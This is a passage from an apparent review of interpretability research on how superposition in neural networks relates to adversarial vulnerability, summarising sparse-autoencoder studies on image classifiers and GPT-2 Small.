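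Gorton and Lewis then trained SAEs on ResNet18 image classifiers, some of which had undergone adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Attacks on an ordinary classifier also increased the number of active features, from 126 to 351 in the last layer under PGD. Gorton and Lewis interpret both results as signs that attacks exploit superposition. However, they could not measure or control superposition directly in these networks, and a robust classifier's activations might be easier to reconstruct for another reason.

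*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism in a small classifier whose interference could be calculated. PGD found perturbations that matched the predicted ones with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

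In larger image classifiers, interference predicted the pattern of an attack better when the classes had fewer dimensions to share. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when a narrow layer left 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, and 0.16 with 10 dimensions. Without a narrow layer, it rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that made the network use fewer of its dimensions. Attacks also succeeded when the correlation was low, which suggests that those attacks had another cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

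Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link. They used an SAE to estimate a network's effective number of features,

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features give $F=4$, but if one of the four has 97% of the activation, $F$ is only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

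Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60% when small networks had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled it when they had to distinguish only two. Larger networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. A network can therefore become more robust while superposition increases. Distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is much harder, so the results of Gorton and Lewis could still fit this pattern. The measure depends on the quality of the SAE, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparing networks, not for counting features literally.

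One explanation for why adversarial training sometimes reduces superposition is that the network drops its most fragile features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the same kind of toy model on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features, even when ordinary training kept all 100. But the weak features were the obvious ones to drop anyway, because they were 30 times smaller, so losing one added only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as losing a strong one.

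A second paper by Elimadi, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), extends the work to a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies of the 2019 model GPT-2 Small on the same text, one normally and one with adversarial perturbations to make it robust. An SAE reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary copy's, and 26% fewer features were active on a test of grammar and names. Explaining almost all of the model's behaviour on this test took 2,000 internal connections in the robust copy and 16,000 in the ordinary one, but a rougher explanation took fewer connections in the ordinary copy. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could still change the robust copy's SAE readings. Repeating the one-token attacks on both copies would help to show how much of the weakness comes from the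 activations.
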